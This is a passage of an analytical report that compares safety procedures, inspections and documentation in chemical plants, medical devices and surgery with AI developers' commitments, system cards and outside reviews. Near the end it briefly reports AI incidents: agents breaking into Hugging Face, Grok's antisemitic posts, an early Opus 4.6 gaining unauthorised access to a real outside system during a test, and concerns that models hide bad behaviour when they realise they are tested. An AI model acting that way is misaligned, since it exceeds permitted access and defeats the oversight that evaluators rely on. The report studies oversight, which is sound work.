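No researcher has randomly assigned management systems to companies, but regulators have randomly assigned inspections, which removes the selection effect. Ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces are particularly unreliable, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), because inspectors don't normally choose workplaces at random.

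California's safety regulator chose some workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible ones that the regulator hadn't picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign of harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival.

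A far larger federal trial, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces, some of which OSHA selected for inspection by lottery. In the preregistered analysis, selection reduced injuries serious enough to cause days off work by 3% over about four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected workplaces, so the effect of an inspection was about 3% / 0.8, or roughly 4%. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

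In their published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel put the reduction at 9% over five years, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection. The longer period explains part of the difference in the number of injuries. Another likely reason is that OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, so the simple comparison understates the effect.

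The randomised estimates for inspections are less than half the 20% effect that the matched study found for certification, though the two interventions differ enough that the numbers are only roughly comparable. A management system that operates every day may do more good than a single inspection. But matching probably did not remove all selection bias, since ISO-style certificates attract managers who would have improved safety anyway. The true effect of certification therefore seems likely to be somewhat below 20%.

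### Responsible Care and pollution

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code, shows that a procedural commitment can also coincide with worse results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 US plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of that decline.

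To correct for selection, they used two sets of instruments. One was based on the characteristics of a firm's other plants. The other was based on whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and on how many firms in its part of the industry took part. Both sets are open to the same kind of doubt as the instrument in their accident study. For example, long-standing members of the association might have owned older plants, which may be harder to clean up. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that the code reduced pollution.

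King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* explains how this could happen. The code contained more than 100 management practices, but it set standards for firms' actions, not their results. It required an "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Firms also assessed themselves, and outsiders would find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones once all of them had signed the code.

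King and Lenox conclude from their data that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. They take seriously the other ways that defenders say voluntary codes can change behaviour. Executives may improve a plant to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers, absorb new norms, or learn useful techniques at industry meetings. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which twice gave its own assessment of a member to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

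The same code may have prevented some accidents, as the earlier estimates suggest, but not pollution. One plausible reason is that a chemical company pays for much of the damage from an accident on its own site, including injured workers, ruined equipment and lost production, while its pollution mostly harms other people. The company therefore benefits from following advice on preventing accidents even if nobody checks, but following advice on cutting pollution may only add to its costs.

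### Everyday injuries and major accidents

The good results for certificates and inspections all concern ordinary workplace injuries, while AI safety frameworks are mainly about disasters. Most of the encouraging evidence is therefore highly relevant to AI only if the habits that prevent a crushed finger also prevent an explosion.

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The Baker panel, an independent group that reviewed BP's US refineries, concluded that the company had mistaken those rates for a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions and releases. Elliott and colleagues quote the panel's finding that this "created a false sense of confidence."

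The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, reached a similar conclusion about the injury rates. Operators had overfilled a tower during a start-up, using instruments that staff had already reported as faulty. Nobody carried out the safety review that BP's procedures required before start-up. The refinery therefore had several of the right procedures on paper, including ones that could have prevented the accident. The Board still maintains in its *Process Safety Management Fact Sheet* that process safety management can prevent major accidents, and it wants OSHA to give employees the authority to stop work.

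People remember the Texas City explosion because it contrasted so starkly with the plant's injury rate, so it can't show that injury rates are generally misleading. To look for a general pattern, Elliott and colleagues linked injury records to major-accident reports at 1,086 US plants from 1996 to 2000. They counted an accident as major if it caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

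The 53 plants that had a major accident recorded fewer injuries and illnesses than the others, at 2.62 per 100 workers a year against 3.46. This is mostly a difference between industries. Poultry processors have high injury rates and hold modest amounts of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have low injury rates and hold large amounts.

To correct for this, they gave each plant a hazard score. For every regulated chemical on site, they divided the largest amount held by the threshold for compulsory reporting, took the base-2 logarithm, and added up the results. A plant with four times the threshold of one chemical and twice that of another scores 2 + 1 = 3. After they adjusted for this score, no statistically significant link remained between everyday injuries and major accidents, though there was weak evidence that plants with more than ten injuries per 100 workers had more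 chemical accidents that hurt people.

With so few major accidents, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Its results do mean that a low injury rate can't confidently be used as proof that a plant is safe from disaster. Rare accidents may need their own precautions, and managers have weaker reasons to pay for them. As Elliott and colleagues point out, a company that prevents injuries soon sees its compensation costs fall, whereas the savings from preventing an explosion are hard to see. At an average of one accident per plant every 40 years, a manager who runs a plant for five years has only about a 12% chance of experiencing one.

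Safety surveys may be better warning signs than injury counts. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a survey at 12 plants of one company, in which scores had a correlation of −0.87 with injury rates. Workers' answers predicted injuries better than managers' did. Researchers have found it much harder to validate such surveys against major accidents, because there are so few of them.

### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

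These studies suggest that procedures work best when a company gains from the safety they produce, when following them costs little, and when a regulator enforces them. This inference comes from a handful of industries, and no one has tested it on AI developers, but it gives some idea of which AI commitments are likely to improve safety.

Developers gain directly from preventing ordinary failures. Customers leave if an AI agent deletes their files or leaks their data, so a developer has good reason to investigate such incidents properly whether or not it has promised to. It has less reason to prevent catastrophes because most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as it does with pollution. The developer would suffer too, and might go out of business, but it can't lose more than it has. Procedures aimed at everyday reliability are therefore the most likely to work without supervision, but they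 matter least for catastrophic risk.

Looking for safety problems can cost much less than fixing them. For its 2026 proposal, the EPA estimated that outside audits would cost about $7.5 million a year across the industry, compared with about $168 million for installing safer technology. AI developers face a similar gap. Writing a Risk Report takes staff time, while delaying a model in a competitive market could cost far more. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause partly because less careful competitors might carry on. A chemical plant that stops for repairs also loses sales to rivals, but it can usually reopen with the same product a month later, by which time an AI model can be out of date. I expect developers to keep cheap reporting promises fairly reliably and to find reasons to avoid expensive follow-up.

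California's SB 53 partly regulates AI developers by giving their published frameworks legal force, which Responsible Care never had. But it mostly holds developers to texts they wrote themselves, whereas OSHA's rule specifies who must be on the hazard team, which equipment to test and how soon to investigate an incident. The inspection trials also depended on officials who could enter a workplace and issue penalties for what they found, and SB 53 does not provide for routine visits like these.

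AI developers also lack a reasonable understanding of how their systems fail, which chemical engineers take for granted. A hazard team can calculate the pressure at which a vessel bursts, and an inspector can measure how far a pipe has corroded. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a model that might be misaligned. A developer can copy every step of process safety management, from the hazard analysis to the audit every three years, and still not know which limits to write into its procedures.

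## Documentation in medical device quality systems and AI releases

Much of what AI developers promise is documentation, such as a safety framework, a Risk Report every few months and a system card with each new model. Medical device makers have had similar duties for almost fifty years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first prescribed manufacturing practices for them in 1978 and added rules on design in the 1990s. On 2 February 2026 it incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 into its regulation, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). Each maker must run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, making, checking and correcting its products.

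### What a device maker has to write down

Suppose a company is designing an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Design controls require the company to start from users' needs, such as a nurse's need to notice quickly when the tube is blocked. Engineers turn this need into a requirement they can test, such as an alarm of 70 decibels within ten seconds. In verification, they check whether the pump meets the requirement, for example by measuring the alarm with a sound meter. In validation, they check whether it meets the need by finding out whether nurses on a noisy ward hear the alarm. A pump can pass verification but fail validation if 70 decibels is too quiet for the ward.

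Document control keeps everyone working from the same version. Authorised staff approve each drawing or instruction before anyone uses it, and the company withdraws old versions. Otherwise the engineers might choose a louder speaker while assembly workers keep fitting the old one because they are following last year's drawing.

If hospitals complain about missed alarms, the rules on corrective and preventive action require the company to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. The company also has to look for problems that haven't happened yet, perhaps in another pump with the same speaker. In management reviews, senior managers look at complaints, audit results and unfinished corrective actions at planned intervals, so the missed alarms should reach someone who can pay for a redesign.

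These records improve safety when someone other than the writer uses them. If one batch of speakers is faulty, production records show which pumps contain them, so the company can recall 400 pumps instead of 40,000. A reviewer who reads why the engineers chose 70 decibels can object before the pump goes on sale.

The FDA considers ISO 13485 substantially similar to its old rules, although the new rule specifically requires risk management. The new rule also lets FDA inspectors read management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits, which were previously exempt. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a set of questions and answers, argues that this adds no burden because manufacturers already show these documents to other regulators. The change lets more people check a company's decisions, but internal auditors may write less candidly if they expect a government inspector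 to read their reports.

### When compliance crowds out quality

The FDA's *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality* (2011) examines why manufacturers struggled to adopt the best quality practices. According to Newberger's *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality* (2011), the agency drew on interviews with quality experts inside and outside the FDA, anonymised interviews with companies, its own databases of adverse events and recalls, and a search of articles, conferences and the press.

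Companies said in the interviews that they often had to put compliance ahead of quality, because a compliance failure was more likely to bring a citation or a warning letter. They also said the rules could discourage improvements, because if a company made its device safer, the FDA might require it to update or recall the ones it had already sold. The maker of the infusion pump would then have a reason not to fix the quiet alarm.

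Companies have an interest in blaming the regulator, but the FDA's own head of device compliance, Steven Silverman, described much the same behaviour. In Citeline's *Root Cause Analysis A Key Element Of FDA’s ‘Case For Quality’*, he says firms often work on the violations an inspector has cited "to the exclusion of systemic fixes." In his conference slides, *Update on FDA Medical Device Quality Initiatives* (Silverman, 2014), he reports that the agency saw the same problems year after year and asks whether it was using the right methods.

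The statistics in the 2011 report are weaker evidence than its interviews. Reports of serious adverse events had grown 8% a year faster than the industry since 2001, a pace that would more than double them relative to the industry in ten years (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16). Newberger, writing for a law firm's blog, objected that the FDA had not adjusted the counts for the number of devices in use, even though its own report recommended doing so. She also noted that the FDA had been reminding companies to report, that a report required only that the device "may have caused or contributed" to the harm, and that heart devices accounted for a growing share of the reports but heart patients are often old and ill.

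Such an adjustment can make a large difference to recall figures. *Case for Quality* (Silverman, 2014) reports 832 recalls in 2008 and 1,190 in 2012, a rise of 43%. Device listings with the FDA rose from 117,618 to 157,441 over the same period, so recalls per 1,000 listings rose by only about 7%, from 7.1 to 7.6. Listings are a poor proxy for devices in use, since one listed product may sell ten units and another a million. The most serious class of recall also rose from 14 to 57, far faster than listings, though 2008 was an unusually low year. Newberger's objection therefore accounts for most of the overall increase but doesn't show that devices were getting safer.

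### Measured results from the Case for Quality

The FDA responded with the Case for Quality, a programme that treats compliance as a baseline and tries to reward practices that make better devices. FDA's *Case for Quality* says that, in the review behind the programme, manufacturers that managed common production risks often received fewer complaints and had lower quality costs than their competitors. This could be just a selection effect.

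The main trial began in January 2018. The CMMI Institute's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results* describes how appraisers certified by the institute visited factories and mostly questioned the people doing the work instead of reading their documents. In exchange, the FDA skipped some routine inspections and reviewed certain manufacturing changes faster. The FDA withheld the appraisal questions because organisations in other industries had treated the same method as a checklist and produced paperwork to satisfy it.

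The appraisals supported what companies had said in 2011, that manufacturers had built their systems for corrective and preventive action more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems. When the FDA asked for performance data, participants at first sent what they thought it wanted, such as the share of corrective actions they had completed on schedule. A factory can score 100% on that measure without fixing anything important. Companies sent more useful figures, such as how much they scrapped and how many products they made correctly the first time, only after the organisers changed the form.

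By June 2019 the pilot had 46 active sites. According to the report, participants improved their quality performance by 11% to 46% over a year, and 85% of the 236 people surveyed said the appraisal directly helped product quality. Participants submitted 98 manufacturing changes under the faster review, and 55% of them were meant to improve quality directly or indirectly.

These results are weak evidence of what the programme caused. The pilot had no comparison group and admitted only sites in good standing with regulators, so a selection effect is almost certain. Participants paid for the appraisals and supplied much of the evidence. The main results are factory measures and opinions, and don't include a rate of patient injuries. The FDA still considered the pilot a success, and FDA's *Voluntary Improvement Program* (2023) describes its permanent successor. The pilot is better evidence that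 companies were working to produce documentation than that the programme fixed this problem.

### One checklist in two settings

Surgery allows a more direct test, because researchers have measured deaths before and after hospitals adopted the same kind of safety procedure. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity, mention allergies, check that they have given antibiotics and count the sponges, and the ticks on the form only record that they went through these items.

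*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on the introduction of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial health ministry had ordered hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

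| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Both declines at the eight hospitals were statistically significant, but neither was in Ontario. A small sample can't explain Ontario's result, because it had nearly thirty times as many operations. If the checklist had cut deaths there by the same proportion as in the first study, about 400 patients would have died in the later period instead of about 690. The confidence interval for Ontario runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives.

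Ontario's patients had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, and about 60% of them had outpatient surgery. But this can't be the whole explanation. Among emergency patients, who were at much higher risk, the death rate fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, which was not statistically significant either.

The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its administration. The researchers told each hospital where its existing practice fell short and visited in person. In Ontario, more than a third of the hospitals started in the same month, April 2010, shortly before public reporting began. Almost all the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist published an article on these reports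 titled *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

There is good reason to doubt Ontario's compliance figure of nearly 100%. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and even after training only 56.7% of patients received all six, up from 34.2%. Those hospitals still had the large fall in deaths. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Haynes and colleagues counted steps while Ontario counted forms, and Ontario's figure dates from 2013, after the period in which the researchers measured deaths. But if a hospital has to publish its compliance and an employee decides whether a checklist counts as complete, a figure near 100% is very weak evidence of what happened in the operating room.

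Some of the Ontario data are evidence against blaming the result on compulsion alone. All but four of the 101 hospitals ran a special training or education programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably because they were keener on it, did no better than late adopters.

The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so its estimate of the checklist's effect included anything else that improved care during the study, such as the researchers' presence. Later results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes one American hospital study in which infections after bowel surgery fell by half while the overall death rate hardly changed. Most plausibly, the checklist helps somewhat when a team uses it to find its own weak points, and requiring a completed form doesn't reliably lead teams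 to use it that way.

### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

AI companies' compliance records have a similar weakness, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In 2023 fifteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and report the models' limitations, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies.

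Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, which is only moderately good, since two people guessing would agree on about half. The whole team then settled the differences. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the promise to "advance privacy".

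The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model, where eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

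The scores measure what companies disclose, so they can understate or overstate what companies do. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well but score zero for security because it disclosed nothing. Such secrecy may be sensible. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, so most of them got full marks for watermarking without doing anything.

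Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, and Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' business practices.

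### Late and missing system cards

A system card lets outsiders check a developer's judgement of a particular model. Without one, Zinner could not have compared Anthropic's stock-market filing with its verdict on its newest model. In 2025, three prominent models went on release without such a document:

| Model | Released | System card or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an "experimental" version | 16 April 2025, about three weeks later |
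| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, six weeks later |

Each company could argue that it had broken no promise. Google treated the first release as experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need a separate card. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never signed the White House commitments.

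OpenAI's argument exposes a gap in the original promise. As Wang and colleagues note, the version that OpenAI and Google signed covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and it gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. The promise covered GPT-4.1, which was clearly better than GPT-4, if "current" meant July 2023, when they signed, but probably not if it meant the day of release. The procedural commitment to publish a system card therefore contained a capability condition, and the developer decided whether its model met it.

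Soon after xAI released Grok 4, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He may well have been right, but for six weeks nobody outside xAI could see which tests it had run or how the model had done. Infusion pump buyers would be in the same position if the manufacturer told them it had tested the alarm and would send the results later.

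All three companies did better with their next major models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google and xAI published model cards with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 that November. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so developers can no longer skip the report by deciding that a model isn't advanced enough, although they can still publish one with little detail.

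### Does poor documentation go with worse outcomes?

Incident counts for the companies that Wang and colleagues scored need to be adjusted for how capable each company's systems are and how much they do. OpenAI had the best score, and in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, while Apple had the worst score and no comparable incident. But OpenAI builds far more capable systems and gives them far more to do, so concluding that higher scores predict worse outcomes would repeat the mistake of comparing adverse events without counting the devices in use. Researchers would need a denominator such as hours of autonomous work by models of similar ability, which developers don't routinely publish.

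The 2025 releases give a slightly better comparison because all three models were near the frontier. xAI took longer than Google to publish and had the worst public failure. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the code around the model.

That failure came the day before Grok 4's release and involved an earlier version, so the missing card can't have caused it. Haste or a small safety team could explain both the failure and the late card. If so, a late card would be a useful warning sign, even though publishing it sooner wouldn't have prevented the failure. But one case is weak evidence, because with three developers, chance alone would match the worst outcome with the worst documentation one time in three. The two don't actually match here, because the model with no card was GPT-4.1, and no widely reported failure on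 that scale followed its release.

Researchers could learn more from the cards' contents than from whether the cards were late, just as the FDA learned more from a factory's scrap rate than from its record of closing corrective actions on time. After each serious incident, researchers could check whether the developer had described that kind of failure in advance, what it had promised to do about it, and whether it had done so. A card that had described the danger months earlier would show that the developer's tests had worked but its follow-up had not. If no card had mentioned the danger, researchers could then examine the tests.

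## Inspection, certification and outside review

A system card is a developer's own account of its tests, so readers have to trust the developer unless an outsider has checked the account. Many industries rely on outside checks, by either government inspectors or auditors the company hires. Their verdicts are useful as warnings only if organisations that do badly in a review later have more failures than those that do well.

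The best direct test comes from medical devices. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked 4,767 FDA inspections to 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. Earlier research counted the violations inspectors found, but that count can fall either because the plant has improved or because the inspector has become less thorough. Ball prefers recalls as a measure because they are "hard to manipulate" (*UI study*, Cutting Tool Engineering).

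### Measuring the risk of a recall

An FDA inspection ends in one of three outcomes: no action, voluntary action (the plant should correct some problems itself) or official action (the problems are serious enough for the FDA to step in). Raw counts of the recalls that followed each outcome would be misleading, because a plant inspected in 2001 had five more years in which to have a recall than one inspected in 2006.

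Ball and colleagues instead used a Cox model. It estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which a plant has recalls at a given time:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all plants share. The x's are facts about a plant, such as its inspection outcome and how many products it makes, and each β measures how strongly that fact is associated with recalls. To estimate the β's, researchers compare each plant that had a recall with every other plant that could have had one at the same time t. The baseline cancels out of that comparison, so researchers don't need to know how it changes over time. A β of 0.19, for example, multiplies the hazard by e^0.19 ≈ 1.21, a 21% increase.

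The basic Cox model follows each plant only until its first recall. That would have left out much of the data here, since one plant had 92 recalls. Ball and colleagues used a recurrent-event version, which keeps a plant in the comparison after a recall and counts its later ones.

Inspection outcomes predicted recalls well when an investigator first visited a plant, but became unreliable when the same investigator returned. In the online appendix, at the model's baseline level of familiarity, a plant that needed no action had a recall hazard about 27% lower than one facing official action (e^(−0.31) ≈ 0.73). Each further visit by the same investigator added about 0.16 to that exponent. After two more visits, the exponent was −0.31 + 0.32 = 0.01, so a clean result no longer predicted a lower recall hazard.

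Whatever the outcome of the inspection, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is less certain because the data contain 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

### Why familiar inspectors might do worse

Siemsen suggests that a plant can relax its standards once its managers and a returning investigator get to know each other. Ball also mentions a risk that inspectors become complacent (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017).

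The same pattern could also appear if the FDA sent investigators back to plants it already considered risky, but Ball and colleagues have decent evidence against this. The pattern held when they looked only at routine inspections, and a plant's last inspection outcome and recent recalls didn't predict how often the same investigator returned. Plants making the highest-risk devices did tend to get the same investigator again, but the model controls for the type of device.

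The result also held when the model compared each investigator's repeat visits with that investigator's own first visits, so it probably doesn't just reflect weaker investigators making more of the repeat visits.

Recalls rose after repeat visits. They should have fallen if plants had fixed whatever the investigator found, so this is evidence against the more optimistic explanation that such fixes stopped bad results from predicting later problems.

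The rival explanation that worries me most, to put it in the terms of the earlier sections, is reporting bias.

 

Manufacturers decide on most US recalls, and an investigator who knows a plant well may persuade the manufacturer to recall faulty products that a newcomer would have missed. More recalls would then indicate better inspection. Results in the appendix partly address this possibility. The recall hazard rose with familiarity only when the same investigator inspected the plant twice in a row. If a colleague had inspected in between, greater familiarity was associated with a lower hazard. An investigator who returns after a gap still knows the plant, so knowledge alone can't explain the extra recalls.

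Returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to call for official action, so they don't seem to have been more lenient either. That estimate is imprecise, but it fits the simple explanation that an investigator keeps checking the same things and the plant's staff learn what they are.

According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall. A rough check gives a smaller benefit. If recall risk is 21% higher on an investigator's second visit to a plant and 57% higher on all later visits, average risk across the study's 4,767 inspections is about 9% higher than with first visits alone, so full rotation would cut recalls by about 8%. The benefit would be larger if repeat visits are concentrated at plants with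 many recalls. Even at 8%, each avoided recall would cost only about $20,000 in travel. But the paper's estimate comes from a statistical model, and nobody has tested rotation in an experiment.

### Compulsory certification under Responsible Care

Certification was more disappointing in the chemical industry, where, in 2005, Responsible Care began requiring its members to be certified by a third party. Li and colleagues compared how accidents changed at member and non-member plants, using 10,315 observations from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents, even after correcting for firms' choice to join Responsible Care.

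The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. If each observation is one plant in one year, and plants had accidents at the rate in the EPA's national data (0.0255 a year), the study would cover about 263 accidents. The comparison splits these into four groups (members and non-members, before and after 2005), with about 66 in each if the groups are equal. The standard error of the estimated effect, on a logarithmic scale, is then about √(4/66) ≈ 0.25. An effect would have to be 2.8 times that size, or about 0.69, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which corresponds to halving the accident rate. The study is therefore good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but provides little evidence about a 20% one.

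An inspection can predict failures without preventing them, so a finding that certification had no effect would not contradict the device study. For example, if 20 of 100 plants are dangerous, each with a 10% chance of an accident each year, and the other 80 each have a 2% chance, the expected total is 3.6 accidents a year. An inspector fails 15 of the dangerous plants and, by mistake, 8 of the safer ones. The plants that failed have an average risk of 7.2%, against 2.5% for those that passed, so the inspector's verdict is a good predictor. But if nobody repairs anything, the expected total is still 3.6 accidents a year.

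If the 15 dangerous plants that failed make repairs and become as safe as the others, expected accidents fall to 2.4 a year, and the plants that failed now have a lower average risk than those that passed. The inspection has done a lot of good, but failing it no longer predicts higher risk. A strongly predictive verdict can therefore be a sign that plants are not acting on it.

If every member of an industry program must be certified, certification doesn't distinguish safe members from dangerous ones. It prevents accidents only if auditors find problems that the plant didn't already know about and the plant fixes them. Responsible Care members already had to audit themselves, so outside certification may have added little.

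### What makes a review informative

The two studies and the randomised inspection trials suggest which features to look for in a review, but none tested those features individually.

For preventing failures, the most important feature of a review is probably the consequences of a bad result. The inspections that reduced injuries in California came from a regulator that could impose penalties, whereas the chemical association had never expelled a member for breaking its code. For predicting failures, it matters more that reviewers can give a range of verdicts and are willing to give bad ones.

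Access limits what any reviewer can find. An FDA investigator can watch the production line and read its records, while someone who sees only a company's written argument can check whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts but not whether those facts are true.

The device study supports rotating inspectors. It also suggests that having a separate employer isn't enough to make them independent, because FDA investigators didn't work for the plants and still became less effective after a visit or two. The evidence is weakest on whether it matters who pays the auditor. A company that pays its own auditor can hire a more agreeable one next year, which is a good reason for suspicion, but neither study compared auditors paid by the company with auditors paid by someone else.

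### When Anthropic must let reviewers in

Anthropic has the most detailed public rules on outside review of an AI developer's risk assessments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversees the policy), board or Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the omissions are serious enough.

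GovAI criticised these conditions as narrow when Anthropic introduced them in February 2026, and compared the arrangement to a company grading its own homework. In April, version 3.2 of the policy widened them by letting the Trust, whose members hold no equity in Anthropic, request a review of any Risk Report. The Trust must now also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people doing the work or their managers. These people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has legal reasons to withhold, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

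The policy is much weaker on how reviews affect decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment. A critical review can embarrass Anthropic and influence its next report, but it normally comes after the decision, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to act on it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. The Trust has more power if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, since the board and the Trust must then both approve the report.

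### What METR's reviews found

In practice, Anthropic has allowed more review than it promised. METR reviewed parts of both the February and the August 2026 Risk Reports, at a time when Anthropic hadn't concluded that any model was past the threshold. METR's *Updates* lists a series of such reviews since October 2025. Four of them reached these verdicts:

| Published | Subject | Did METR agree with Anthropic about the level of risk? | Main criticism |
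|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by models | Yes | Doubts about some of the arguments and evidence |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Tests may miss bad behaviour if the model realises it is in a test |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February Risk Report | Yes, because of later evidence | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August Risk Report | Yes | A model had plausibly crossed the threshold already |

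METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, so its overall verdict has so far been about as informative as a certificate that everyone gets. This may be because Anthropic was right every time. The reviews differ in their criticisms, some of which are serious. In May, METR (2026) wrote that, from Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field of research. It also advised Anthropic to survey more of its staff about how they use the models and to look for earlier signs of acceleration.

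In March, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, and suspected there was more to find. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January. METR's suspicion was broadly right, but it was so vague that almost any later discovery would have fitted it. The incident also happened before the review, so it wasn't a later failure that METR could have predicted.

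The way Anthropic found that incident is better evidence for outside review, because preparing material for a reviewer exposed a gap in the company's own investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had already searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents. While assembling material to share with METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these included the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

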